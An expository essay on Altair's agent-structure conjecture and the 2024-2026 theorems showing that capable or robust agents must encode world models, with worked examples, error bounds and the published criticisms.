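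Altair describes an ideal agent as an algorithm in the project's closing talk, *Talk transcript what structure is and why it matters*. The agent gives a probability to every possible world, updates these probabilities after each observation, works out what every possible action would do in every world, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. No real machine could do this, but Altair expects many approximations to perform almost as well. The conjecture is the converse, that a system which performs almost ideally is such an approximation. Altair says that "naively the answer is no" because of lookup tables. The formalism is meant to find conditions under which the answer would be yes.

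### Two coupled systems

The setting has two parts that exchange signals. Altair calls one the environment and the other the policy, whether or not the policy is an agent. "Program" is a clearer word for the policy, because its mechanism matters here as well as its behaviour.

The environment has a state s, and the program has a memory m. For simplicity, every observation and every action is a single bit. Four functions run the whole system:

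- obs(s) is the observation that the environment produces in state s.
- Φₚ(m, o) is the program's new memory after observation o.
- act(m) is the action that the program takes with memory m.
- Φₑ(s, a) is the environment's next state after action a.

Putting them together gives one full cycle:

s_next = Φₑ(s, act(Φₚ(m, obs(s))))

A lamp with two buttons, 0 and 1, is about the smallest useful example. In environment A, button 1 turns the lamp on and button 0 turns it off. In environment B, the buttons are reversed. The program's only input is whether the lamp is on, and it stores only which button it pressed last. It presses the same button again if the lamp is on and the other button if the lamp is off.

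Suppose the lamp starts off and the memory starts at 0. The program reads "off", so it changes its memory to 1 and presses button 1. In environment A, the lamp comes on and the program keeps pressing button 1. In environment B, the lamp stays off, so the program switches to button 0 at the second step and the lamp comes on.

The program and the environment affect each other only through these signals. An agent in the real world is made of the same matter as its surroundings, which can damage it or change how it works. Altair leaves this out to have any chance of making progress.

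### Many environments, one score

A theorem needs a class of environments, ENV. These are the possible worlds a program might face, such as the examples in a network's training data or even different laws of physics. They share one set of states, so that performance in one can be compared with performance in another. The theorem also needs a class of programs, POL. It should include lookup tables, utility maximisers, approximate utility maximisers, and whatever algorithms real machine learning models use, even if nobody yet understands them.

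Every program runs in every environment, and each run produces a sequence of environment states. A function perf(π, t) gives program π a single score for all its runs up to time t. Altair places almost no requirements on this function. A program should presumably score lower than another if every state in its runs is worse than every state in the other's.

For the lamp, we can define a program's score as the number of steps after which the lamp is on, averaged over the two environments. In ten steps, the switching rule scores 10 in A and 9 in B, for an average of 9.5. Without advance information about the wiring, the first press is a guess, so no program can average more than that. A program that always presses button 1 scores 10 in A and 0 in B, for an average of 5.

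This average is a simple case of expected utility, which Altair considers the most natural measure. Expected utility requires a utility function over states and a probability for each environment. The probabilities can be equal unless there are infinitely many environments, in which case Altair would give more weight to those with shorter descriptions. The weights should also be ones that an agent could reasonably anticipate. This measure does not assume that only utility maximisers will score well, since a program could work quite differently and still tend to push the world towards better states.

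Altair suspects that a theorem could use a ranking of the states from worst to best instead of the numbers. But it is unclear when a ranking of states also determines a ranking of collections of runs. For example, if one program reaches the best state in one environment and the worst in another, and a second program reaches a middling state in both, the ranking of states alone doesn't show which program did better.

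### Why following a wall is not enough

Whether the theorem is true can depend on which environments ENV contains. Suppose it contains only mazes without loops, and a program succeeds if it ever reaches the end. A program can then succeed every time by following the left-hand wall. At each junction it goes left if it can, otherwise straight on, otherwise right, and at a dead end it turns back.

The rule works because the corridors of such a maze branch like a tree. A walker that follows the wall goes down each branch, comes back, and moves on to the next, so it uses each stretch of corridor at most once in each direction. In a maze of 1,000 squares, it reaches the end in fewer than 2,000 moves without keeping a map or comparing routes.

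The rule can fail in mazes with loops, because the walker can circle a detached block of wall forever. But a program doesn't have to be an agent to handle loops. A walker that marks a passage each time it goes through can explore any finite maze by following a fixed rule about the marks. In the talk, Altair says that a program that did well in all mazes would be impressive but not necessarily an agent.

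The lamp example has the same defect. The switching rule performs perfectly however long it runs, but it does no planning. If ENV contained only the two lamp environments, the theorem would be false under any sensible definition of agent structure.

ENV can also be too varied. Altair lists "all mathematically valid functions" among the possible classes. If all of them count equally, nothing a program does or learns helps it predict its next observation, and all programs do equally well on average. The theorem needs environments that differ enough that fixed rules fail, but have enough in common that learning helps.

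### The two filters

The first filter keeps the programs that perform well enough:

POL(t, r) = {π : perf(π, t) ≥ r}

Any successful program has a lookup table that behaves identically for t steps, so a table passes whenever the program does. Altair therefore adds a second filter, an upper limit n on the length of the program's description:

POL(t, r, n) = {π : perf(π, t) ≥ r and len(π) ≤ n}

A complete table grows exponentially with time, so it soon exceeds any fixed limit. Any shorter program that produces the same behaviour must exploit some regularity, and Altair proposes that structure comes from this compression.

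If the length limit n is very small, no program in the set performs well, because such short programs are too simple. Altair therefore requires n ≥ len(π_agent), where π_agent is some program that really is an agent. Otherwise the filter would exclude the agents that the theorem is about.

That requirement allows some tables again. Suppose the shortest agent takes 10,000 bits, and a table needs one bit per row. A complete table for 12 steps has 8,190 rows and fits within the limit, but one for 13 steps has 16,382 rows and is too long. Even a limit of a trillion bits, roughly the size of a large language model, allows complete tables for at most 38 steps. So the length limit excludes complete tables only when the run is long enough.

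Incomplete tables are harder to exclude. In the lamp example, the switching rule can produce only two sequences of observations in ten steps, one for each environment, so a table that matches its behaviour needs only 19 of the 2,046 possible rows. If there are k environments and nothing is random, a table needs at most k × t rows. That limit grows in proportion to time rather than exponentially, so the filter is much weaker when there are few environments. This is a good reason to use an infinite class of environments, which Altair favours anyway.

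The length limit also doesn't exclude short programs that aren't agents. The wall-follower is far shorter than any agent, so only the performance filter can remove it.

Altair mentions robustness as an alternative to the length limit. One could enlarge the class of environments until a given table lacks a row for some sequence. An agent may cope with the new environments because it can work out what to do in unfamiliar situations.

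### The hoped-for theorem

Altair replaces the required score r with δ, the shortfall from ideal performance, because no program can pass if r is too high. With two possible actions at each step, there are only 2ᵗ sequences of actions in t steps, which limits how well any program can do. For the lamp over ten steps, the ideal score is 9.5 and always pressing button 1 scores 5, so the shortfall is 4.5.

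The last object is a function struct(π), which scores each program's degree of agent structure from 0 to 1. An ideal agent scores 1, and a lookup table perhaps 0. Altair presumes that most programs would score close to 0, just as most settings of a neural network's parameters perform badly.

The hoped-for theorem is that there is a function ε(t, δ, n) such that every program in POL(t, δ, n) satisfies

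struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n)

In words, a program's running time, shortfall and length together set a minimum for its degree of agent structure. The inequality is trivially true if ε is always 1, since it then guarantees nothing. What makes it interesting is a further condition, that for every length limit n

ε(t, δ, n) → 0 as t → ∞ and δ → 0

so that programs which run for long enough and perform well enough must be almost entirely agent-like. (Altair's post prints δ → ∞, but δ is a shortfall, so δ → 0 must be meant.)

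A limit in two variables may not exist. If ε depended only on the product tδ, for example, the result would depend on whether the shortfall shrank faster than the running time grew, so Altair also considers varying only one variable at a time.

The statement fails if t is fixed and only δ shrinks. A table for t steps can have no shortfall, and a large enough n allows it. If the table's agent structure is 0, then ε has to be 1 no matter how small δ gets.

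If δ is fixed and only t grows, the theorem is plausible only when the shortfall is measured as a total rather than as an average per step. A program that always presses button 1 scores (t − 1)/2 points fewer than the switching rule over t steps. This total eventually exceeds any fixed δ, so the program is excluded. The average per step always stays below one half, so if δ is one half, the program qualifies for every t despite having no agent structure.

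### What is still undefined

Altair does not call any of this a conjecture, because most of its objects have only type signatures, which specify the kinds of input a function takes and output it returns. For example, struct takes a program and returns a number from 0 to 1, but nobody has specified which number. Also unspecified are perf, len, the classes ENV and POL, and the choices between finite and infinite sets of states, discrete and continuous time, and deterministic and random behaviour. The limit statement is neither true nor false until someone specifies them.

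Even the definition of POL is unfinished. Altair writes its members as functions from memory and observation to action, but intends them to have internal structure. Functions have no length, so the members of POL have to be descriptions, in some language, of how to compute those functions.

The hardest gap to fill is struct. Dovetail, Altair's research group, treats it as a separate open problem. *Defining agents*, a page from the group's wiki, describes the goal as a formal criterion for whether a system contains an agent and, if so, where. Such a criterion would be useful even without the theorem, because finding an agent would probably involve finding its world model and its values. *Defining agents* suggests starting by detecting optimisation, since successful agents are optimisers.

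The bound would also miss some agents. When a commenter asked about agents hidden inside a larger program, Altair replied that a good measure of structure should detect them, but that the theorem uses performance as evidence of structure, so it would miss an agent that didn't affect performance during the measured period. Such an agent would show up only in the limit.

### Tracy on the structure of programs

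Tyler Tracy, one of Altair's six teammates, tried to work out what a program's structure could be. Tracy's post contrasting insertion sort with quicksort defines structure as a mathematical object that partially describes something. For instance, a road system has the structure of a graph, with towns as points and roads as lines between them. One thing can have many structures at once.

Tracy adds a third sorting program, a version of insertion sort that sorts all but the last item by calling itself and then puts the last item in place. Quicksort also calls itself, while ordinary insertion sort uses one loop inside another. Tracy would still call the new program insertion sort. If that is right, the structure that matters lies deeper than features of the code such as loops.

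Tracy proposes translating all sorting programs into a stricter formal language that contains exactly one insertion sort and one quicksort. Two programs have the same underlying structure if they translate to the same formal program. Tracy suspects that no computer program could carry out this translation in every case. A less ambitious approach is to look for features that all versions of an algorithm share, such as the order in which they compare and swap items.

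Shared features may not be enough to identify the algorithm. A program could make the same comparisons and swaps as quicksort without having anything that corresponds to a pivot. If the translation maps every program with those features to quicksort, concluding that such a program is quicksort is nearly a tautology. Similarly, defining struct to be 1 for every program with low regret would make Altair's theorem true by definition, and therefore useless.

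Tracy then asks which tests could distinguish different kinds of agent. In one test, a program has to add two numbers of up to ten digits each. A table of answers would need about 10²⁰ entries, while a short addition procedure handles every case, so a short program that passes can't be a table. In another, the program has to repeat an earlier number, which a pure reflex agent can't do because it has no memory. But Tracy doubts that such tests always work. A program that wins at the racing game Mario Kart may be tracking its rivals and planning ahead, or it may just have good reflexes.

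A commenter offered a simpler case. A box has a button and a wire coming out of it, and the wire carries current whenever someone presses the button. The box may contain an ordinary switch, or it may send a radio signal to a nearby device, which does some computations and signals back to close the circuit. Concluding that it is only a switch requires assuming that the box works in the simplest way. Tracy partly agreed but pointed out that the delay before the current starts is extra evidence. Tracy suspects that only a few structures would remain possible after tests in enough environments, if running time and size were also known. Another commenter expected this to fail for both toy problems and real ones.

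### Other theorems worth proving

A weaker theorem than Altair's limit statement would be that every program that does better than average has at least some agent structure. Whether this is true would depend mostly on how struct scores simple rules. The wall-follower does much better than a random walker, so either it has a little agent structure or the theorem is false for mazes.

A far stronger result would show that the only program with optimal performance is the one with agent structure. This can't be literally true, because anyone can rewrite a program without changing what it does, and Flint's entangled planner shows how an agent's separate parts might disappear in the process. It could hold only if some further condition, such as being the shortest, picked out one program from those that behave alike.

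Altair also lists the possibility that agent structure is formally undecidable, meaning that no procedure could correctly decide for every program whether it has agent structure. Rice's theorem, which Garrabrant saw as an obstacle, proves this for every non-trivial property of what programs compute. It doesn't automatically apply to properties of how programs are written, such as their length, which is easy to measure. Undecidability would not refute the conjecture, because every good performer could have a high degree of agent structure even if no procedure could calculate that degree for all programs.

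Another candidate covers only one of the three parts, the claim that programs that perform well end up containing a model of the particular environment they are in. Researchers have made the most progress on this form, and *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks and discussion* announces one such result by Santiago Cifuentes.

The limit could also include other variables. One is the size of the class of environments, which might exclude tables even without a limit on length. Another is the distance between the program and the part of the world that determines its score. Including this distance would add the requirement, from Wentworth's 2022 post, that the system steers far-away parts of the world. Altair left both variables out, believing that some fixed choice of each would be enough to show the effect.

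A set of programs, all shorter than some fixed n, would disprove the conjecture if their shortfall went to zero over time while their agent structure stayed at zero. Altair raises this possibility directly after stating the limit. The switching rule already meets both conditions for the lamp, but whether anything similar exists for a class of environments rich enough to be interesting is still an open question.

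### Is length the right limit?

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. A language could have a one-word command for an entire lookup table, and the table would then pass the filter. Algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it, partly solves this problem. Changing from one general-purpose language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between them. A translator of 100,000 bits hardly matters when the limit is a trillion bits, but it makes a limit of 10,000 almost meaningless. Altair's more practical answer is that people know exactly how many bits a machine learning model takes up on a hard drive.

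Altair hopes that the same field will supply a definition of struct. He would write one program, A, that counts as fully agent-like, and measure how many bits of instructions it takes to turn A into another program. Few programs of a given length behave anything like A, so if one does and is only slightly longer than A, it is probably A with small changes. Altair estimates that this argument still needs about 200 pages of work.

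One problem is that the instructions can be destructive. "Delete everything and always press button 1" is very short, so a program that only presses button 1 would count as close to A. The standard definition of information distance avoids this by also counting the instructions needed to get back to A. Rebuilding A from the one-line program takes about as many bits as writing A from scratch, so the two are far apart. *Properties of Algorithmic Information Distance* (2025) shows that a simple modification turns this measure into an exact metric, so, among other things, going through a third program is never shorter than going directly.

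But a distance that counts both directions also puts agents far apart if they store very different amounts of information. If a second agent has the same parts as A plus a million bits of geography in its world model, it is about a million bits away from A. A program that always presses button 1 could be closer to A than the second agent is, so distance in bits can't measure the degree of agent structure. A usable version would have to separate the information a program stores from the way the program is organised.

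A more serious difficulty is that the length limit rules out lookup tables too large to store, but allows short programs that are too slow to run. The ideal agent in Altair's talk takes only a few lines to describe, but it considers every possible action in every possible world. If it plans 100 steps ahead with two actions at each step, it has to evaluate 2¹⁰⁰ plans, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion plans a second, that would take about 40 trillion years.

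In the talk, Altair wants the limit on length to exclude tables and also programs with many precomputed results. But fast programs store results to avoid repeating work, as the Fibonacci cache does. A tight limit therefore favours the slow program over the fast one, although real systems have to act in time.

Altair's formalism sets no limit on computation. Its t counts exchanges with the environment, and a program may compute for any length of time between them. Bounded optimality, an older concept from AI research, would help here. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine would do better in the same environments. A third filter could similarly cap the computation allowed at each step. That would exclude the exhaustive planner, but if Vendrov is right about how much computation search needs, it might exclude every other planner too. The cap would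 have to allow enough computation for an agent to run, just as n has to be at least the length of some agent. A proof would be needed to show that at least one agent fits within both limits and still performs almost ideally.

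## The 2025 theorem that general agents contain world models

Altair's list of theorems worth proving included one about world models alone. Two months before Altair's post, Richens and Everitt (2024) had already proved a result of this kind in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They showed that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

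A causal model records which variables affect which others, so it can predict the effect of an intervention, which is a change someone makes to a variable from outside. Suppose an agent has to guess whether a lawn is wet without seeing it, and knows that someone will hose the lawn with probability q. If the lawn would otherwise be wet with probability p, the overall chance that it is wet is q + (1 − q)p, and a perfect agent changes its guess from "dry" to "wet" when this passes one half. An investigator who raises q and sees the guess change at q = 0.375 can work out that p is 0.2. The investigator can then repeat the test with the sprinkler held on and again with it held off. If the two values of p differ, the sprinkler affects whether the lawn is wet.

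The proof extends this to every variable that affects the agent's success. Richens and Everitt find the mixtures of interventions at which the best policy changes, and use these to calculate the causal links and their probabilities. The post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains intuitively that the agent must know how the direct causes of its success work, then how the causes of those causes work, and so on. If the agent has a small regret, the errors in the calculated probabilities grow in proportion to it, and the method may miss the weakest causal links.

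The conditions are demanding. The agent has to cope with interventions on every relevant variable, including ones it can't observe, though it is allowed to know which intervention has happened. Its decision must also have no effect on the environment. Richens and Everitt's example is a doctor who sorts patients by risk after moving to a ward where the patients have received some treatment. The theorem doesn't cover any treatment the doctor chooses, because that would change the patients. It excludes ordinary MDPs for the same reason, although Richens and Everitt expect that this restriction could be removed.

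### Sequences of goals

In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) study an agent that acts on its environment. The agent's goal varies while the environment stays the same. They prove that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model that predicts the effects of its actions.

The environment is an MDP without a reward. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and never acts at random. (Work from 2026 removes these last two restrictions.)

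The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states, or take one of a set of actions, either now, at the next step or eventually. Richens and colleagues build larger goals by putting simple ones in sequence and by allowing alternatives. For example, a robot might have to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. The two orders are alternatives, and each is a sequence of three sub-goals. The depth of a goal is the length of its longest sequence, so this one has a depth of 3.

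The agent is a goal-conditioned policy. It receives a goal as an input, and its next action can depend on that goal and on everything that has happened so far. Its failure rate δ compares it with the best possible policy. For every goal up to depth n, it must satisfy

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best policy succeeds)

If the best policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent has to achieve it at least 72% of the time. The requirement is a ratio, so the same proportion applies to hard goals. If even the best policy achieves a goal only 1% of the time, the agent must achieve it at least 0.9% of the time.

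Theorem 1 is that the policy of such an agent determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with probability 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and goals up to depth 101, the bound is √(0.5/90), or about 0.07. The bound falls only with the square root of the depth, so guaranteeing an error of 0.01 here would take goals of nearly 5,600 sub-goals. The failure rate matters less. If an agent succeeds only half as often as the best policy (δ = 0.5), the bound at depth 101 is still 0.1, because the agent must do at least that well on every goal up to that depth. Richens and colleagues also derive a sharper estimate for deep goals and small failure rates, in which the error is roughly proportional to δ/√n plus a term proportional to 1/n.

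### The proof as a series of bets

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, restates the proof as a series of bets, which makes it easier to follow. Suppose an investigator wants to find the probability p that action a in state s leads to state s′. The investigator gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

- Take action a first. Then try the transition N times, with at most k successes.
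- Take a different action, b, first. Then try the transition N times, with more than k successes.

For each try, the agent has to go to s and take action a, and the try succeeds if the next state is s′. The first action only places the bet, because the agent can reach s from wherever that action leaves it. Every try then succeeds with probability p whatever the agent does in between, so its best strategy is to pick the more likely side of the bet and carry out the tries.

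Take p = 0.7 and N = 10. The chances of winning each side are as follows.

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | more than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most 8 |

A perfect agent bets on "more than k" up to k = 6 and on "at most k" from k = 7. The investigator sees the switch at 7 and estimates p as 7/10. This requires only the agent's first action for each value of k, so nobody has to carry out the tries.

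The agent would also switch at 7 for other values of p, from about 0.65 to 0.74. More tries narrow this range. With 100 tries and a switch at 70, p must lie between about 0.694 and 0.704 if the agent is perfect.

An imperfect agent can switch in the wrong place, but not by much. If the better side of a bet wins with probability ½ + m, an agent that takes the worse side falls short of the best policy by a fraction

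4m / (1 + 2m)

as Nayebi calculates. At k = 6, m is 0.15 and the shortfall is 0.46. At k = 7 it is 0.38. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 can't afford either mistake, so it still switches at exactly 7. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 could make both of them, but the shortfall at k = 5 or k = 8 is 0.82, which is too much even for this agent. It therefore first switches at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate of p is wrong by at most 0.1.

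The general proof uses the same reasoning. Richens and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can fall far from its average, to show that the switch must come close to pN. Each try has two sub-goals (take action a in s, then land in the right kind of state) and placing the bet adds one more, so N tries make a goal of depth 2N + 1. The example with depth 101 involved 50 tries.

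These bets are a tiny fraction of the goals the theorem's premise covers. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, points out that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. Even with only two sub-goals to choose from at each step, there are 1,024 sequences of ten sub-goals. Any non-empty set of those sequences is a goal, which makes 2¹⁰²⁴ − 1 goals, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. By comparison, an environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. With 50 tries each, about 100,000 bets are enough to estimate them all. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof needs the agent to succeed only at the bets, and that they state the theorem for all goals only for simplicity.

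This makes the premise much more plausible but the conclusion less surprising. The bets are questions about transition probabilities posed as goals, so an agent that answers thousands of them correctly must have the information somewhere. The claim that ordinary goals also contain such questions is more interesting. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

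### Agents that care only about the next step

In their second theorem, Richens and colleagues consider myopic agents, whose goals require only that the next state belong to some set. A perfect myopic agent takes the action most likely to achieve its goal. They prove that no procedure can put any limit on a transition probability by examining such an agent's policy.

The proof uses an environment where all actions have the same effects. Suppose a machine has two buttons, and each turns on a red light with probability p and a green light otherwise. An agent that always presses the first button is optimal whether it wants red or green, and whether p is 0.01 or 0.99. Any other myopic policy would also be optimal in an environment like this, whatever the value of p, so someone who sees only the policy can't rule out any value.

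A myopic policy can still reveal how the probabilities of success for two actions compare. If an agent that wants red presses the first button, that button must be at least as likely as the second to turn on the red light. But the choice doesn't reveal the probabilities themselves, because the agent could press the same button whether they were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.02 and 0.01.

Goals with two sub-goals are already more informative. Suppose the goal is to press the first button and then see red, or press the second and then see green. A perfect agent presses the first button if p is above one half and the second if p is below it. This goal can't be written as a myopic one, because a myopic goal puts no condition on the first action.

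The difference between the two theorems fits the emphasis on far-away outcomes in Kwa's version of the conjecture, but not exactly, because depth is the number of sub-goals in a goal rather than its distance or the time it takes. For example, "eventually reach the other end of the maze" has a depth of 1, however large the maze is.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the proof's procedure for recovering a model. They used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from a random walk of between 500 and 10,000 steps and planned with those estimates. There were ten agents for each walk length. The recovery procedure had access only to the agents' choices.

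These are some of the average errors in the recovered probabilities:

| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth, so its worst-case failure rate was 1, and Theorem 1 guarantees nothing about such an agent. Yet the recovered models were fairly accurate on average, especially for agents with more experience. The average error also fell as the depth of goals that the agents could handle well increased, at about the rate that the theorem gives for the worst case.

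For the agents with the most experience, the error hardly falls after depth 50, probably because the procedure has by then recovered the agent's own model, including its mistakes. A walk of 10,000 steps gives about 100 observations for each of the 100 combinations of state and action. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations gives an average error of about 0.03, which is almost exactly the error that remains.

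So the bets recover a model well, even from agents that don't meet the theorem's premise. The experiment can't show that capable agents have to acquire models, because Richens and colleagues built a model into every agent they tested. Testing that claim would require agents that learned to achieve goals without a built-in model.

### Whether any agent meets the premise

The main published criticism concerns complete failures like those in the experiment. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a guarantee based on an agent's worst goal is uninformative because no realistic agent is competent everywhere. An agent might have a completely wrong model of some part of its environment that it never needs. A single failure there would raise its worst-case failure rate to 1, even if it did everything else perfectly.

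They support this with a proof about agents whose actions depend only on the goal and the current state. If such an agent is less than optimal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, where it exceeds that rate, because small faults accumulate over long sequences. Suppose a delivery robot completes each delivery 99% as often as the best robot could. For a goal of 230 deliveries in a row, it would succeed only about 10% as often as the best robot (0.99²³⁰ ≈ 0.10).

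This result doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which fixes a maximum depth. But for the agents that Lu and colleagues consider, the failure rate can't stay the same as goals get deeper. This affects a natural reading of the error bound, that the error goes to zero with increasing depth at a constant failure rate. These agents have no memory, though, so they are badly suited to sequences of goals. A cleaning robot without memory can't tell whether it has already cleaned the kitchen unless the state records it.

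Lu and colleagues propose to check agents one transition at a time. Their bets also differ from those in the 2025 proof, because the agent chooses between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1. A perfect agent prefers the larger number when p is above (r + 1)/(n + 1). For each transition that passes the check, the error is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

With the earlier figures (probability 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101), this gives an error bound of about 0.04 instead of 0.07. But only the first term shrinks as n grows. When there are many tries, exactly r successes and exactly r + 1 are almost equally likely, so an agent with a small failure rate can choose wrongly over a wide range of r. With the same probability and δ, the error bound never falls below 0.03, and the 2025 bound is better at depths above about 500.

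The check also requires the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it. An investigator therefore can't use it to learn about an unknown environment from an agent's behaviour, but can use it to find where to trust the agent. Lu and colleagues tried it on an agent in a maze with 625 states. When they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed, the agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. The agent behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed.

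They also prove that an agent's behaviour can mislead an investigator who doesn't know how well the agent performs. If an agent performs badly on a set of goals, someone can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour counts as competent. However, the proof guarantees only a small difference between the false model and the true one. For example, suppose the agent succeeds less than half the time at goals of depth 100 that a perfect agent always achieves, and its failure rate in the false model is 0.1. Then at least one transition probability in the false model must be wrong by more than 0.002, but the proof guarantees no larger error.

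Earlier work by Nayebi had already answered part of the criticism by replacing the worst-case failure rate with an average over the bets, so that complete failure on a few of them no longer matters much. The average error in the recovered probabilities is at most a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of tries, plus a term proportional to the average regret. This explains why recovery worked in the 2025 experiment. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) narrows the claim by proving that agents competent at a limited set of actions encode a partial model covering those actions.

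I think these results save the theorem's main idea, but they also make its conclusion more local.

An agent that does well at certain tasks must have information about the transitions those tasks depend on, but it may be wrong about all other transitions.

### What it means for a policy to contain a model

Richens and colleagues count a policy as containing a world model if some procedure can calculate the model from the policy. The procedure uses only the agent's choices, so any two systems that make the same choices contain the same model by this definition, even if one is a planner and the other is a lookup table.

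A table that meets the reduced premise is easy to construct for the environment with 20 states and 5 actions. It needs about 100,000 entries for the first action in each bet. To reach the right state for each try, it can store one action for each pair of current and target states, which adds 400 entries. With the right entries, this table does as well at the bets as any agent could. It has no search process, and none of its entries is a probability, but an investigator could still use it to closely approximate all 2,000 transition probabilities.

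The table has a world model by Garrabrant's loose standard of shared information, but not by Wentworth's, which requires a separate part that a search process can query.

The 50 entries for one transition are all "b" up to some point and all "a" after it, so if the program's length were limited, it could store just the switching point. The 2,000 switching points would then amount to a list of transition probabilities, which is a recognisable world model. This is a small instance of Wentworth's compression argument. The argument doesn't extend to search, because the 400 stored directions already take up less space than the list of probabilities, and replacing them with a planner would save very little.

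In their discussion of limitations, Richens and colleagues say the theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model for anything in particular, such as planning. They also make no claim about what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

"General agents contain world models" also makes the stronger claim that there is no "model-free" path to general agents, because such agents can't avoid learning a world model. A model-free method in machine learning trains an agent without an explicit model of its environment. The theorem shows that if such a method produces a general enough agent, that agent's policy will contain the information that a model would have held. It doesn't show that model-free methods will fail.

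They also infer that a capable network must encode a world model in its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs, because its policy is a function of them. The information must be somewhere in the network, but the activations change with the goal, and a single bet needs only one decision. The lookup table uses only one entry of its "model" to place a bet. Similarly, a network could hold the information in its parameters without ever assembling a whole model in its activations at once.

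The theorem is still an advance on the good regulator theorem, under which a constant response could count as a model. It also avoids a weakness of theorems that attribute beliefs to an agent because its choices are consistent. Richens and colleagues point out that such theorems may assign beliefs even to an agent that acts at random, and that those beliefs need not be true. Their own procedure recovers the actual transition probabilities, so anyone with access to the environment can check the result.

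The recovered model contains less information than the causal model in the 2024 theorem. Suppose each state records whether the sprinkler is on and whether the lawn is wet. The transition probabilities give the chance of each combination at the next step, but they generally don't show whether the sprinkler affects the lawn within a step or the lawn affects the sprinkler. An agent can plan for any goal without knowing this, but it would need to know it to adapt if someone else took control of the sprinkler. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to a new goal.

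Several proposals for AI safety rely on an accurate model of the environment to check an agent's plans before it acts, but people may not have such a model in domains where the agent knows more than they do. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting one from the agent. For this purpose, the agent's mechanism hardly matters, because a model extracted from a lookup table would serve as well as any other if the table were competent at the bets.

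The conjecture is about the mechanism behind an agent's behavior, and the theorem's premise already assumes much of what remains to be shown. It assumes that the agent can accept a new goal from a vast range and respond with suitable actions, which looks like a search process from outside. The theorem doesn't derive that ability or show that a separate part of the agent is responsible for it. It also gives no reason to expect stored values, because the investigator supplies the goal each time. The theorem doesn't apply to a system with one built-in goal, such as a thermostat, however reliably it achieves that goal, because the system has no input for a different one.

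## The 2026 theorems on randomness, hidden state and memory

The 2025 recovery theorem covers only agents that see the full state of their environment and never act at random. Few real agents meet either condition. In February 2026 Cifuentes removed both conditions and proved that much simpler goals are enough to recover a model.

### Agents that toss coins

In the 2025 proof, the agent's first action is a bet on whether a transition will succeed at most k times in N tries, or more than k times. A deterministic agent must choose one, but an agent that acts at random might choose "at most k" 70% of the time, for example. Cifuentes therefore looks at which bet the agent favours for each k, and estimates the transition probability from the value of k at which the favoured bet changes.

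This works only if the agent's failure rate δ is below one half. An agent that tosses a fair coin to place each bet, and then carries out the tries, wins half the time whatever the odds are. Since no policy can do better than winning every time, this agent always does at least half as well as the best policy, even though its bets contain no information about the environment.

Below one half, an agent can hedge only a little. If the better side of a bet wins with probability ½ + m, the agent has to choose that side with a probability of at least

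1 − δ/2 − δ/(4m)

If a transition succeeds 70% of the time, the probability of more than 6 successes in ten tries is 0.65, so an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must choose "more than 6" over "at most 6" at least 78% of the time. The probability of at most 7 successes is 0.62, so the agent must choose "at most 7" over "more than 7" at least 74% of the time. The agent therefore switches from mostly choosing "more than k" to mostly choosing "at most k" at k = 7, which is also where a perfect agent switches.

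For N tries, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ))

With a transition probability of 0.5 and 50 tries, the bound is 0.12 at a failure rate of 0.1 and 0.27 at a failure rate of 0.49. The 2025 bound for a deterministic agent with a failure rate of 0.1 was 0.07. Both bounds shrink with the square root of the number of tries, so randomness makes the recovered model less accurate, but an agent still needs the information. Cifuentes finds the loss of accuracy natural, because randomised algorithms often need less understanding of a problem to solve it than deterministic ones do.

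### Goals about states the agent cannot see

Cifuentes then proves that the same bound holds when the agent receives only observations, even if every state produces the same observation and the agent therefore can't tell which state it is in.

Suppose the cleaning machine has no sensors. Dirt comes back from time to time, and suction works with probability p. If the machine moves left first, it bets that suction will work at most 7 of the first 10 times it sucks on the left square while only that square is dirty. If it moves right first, it bets on more than 7. The machine can't tell when one of these tries happens, but if it then moves and sucks at random forever, it will eventually make all ten, and each will succeed with probability p. Its chance of winning either bet is therefore the same as that of a machine with perfect sight. Only the first move requires knowledge, because the better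 bet depends on p.

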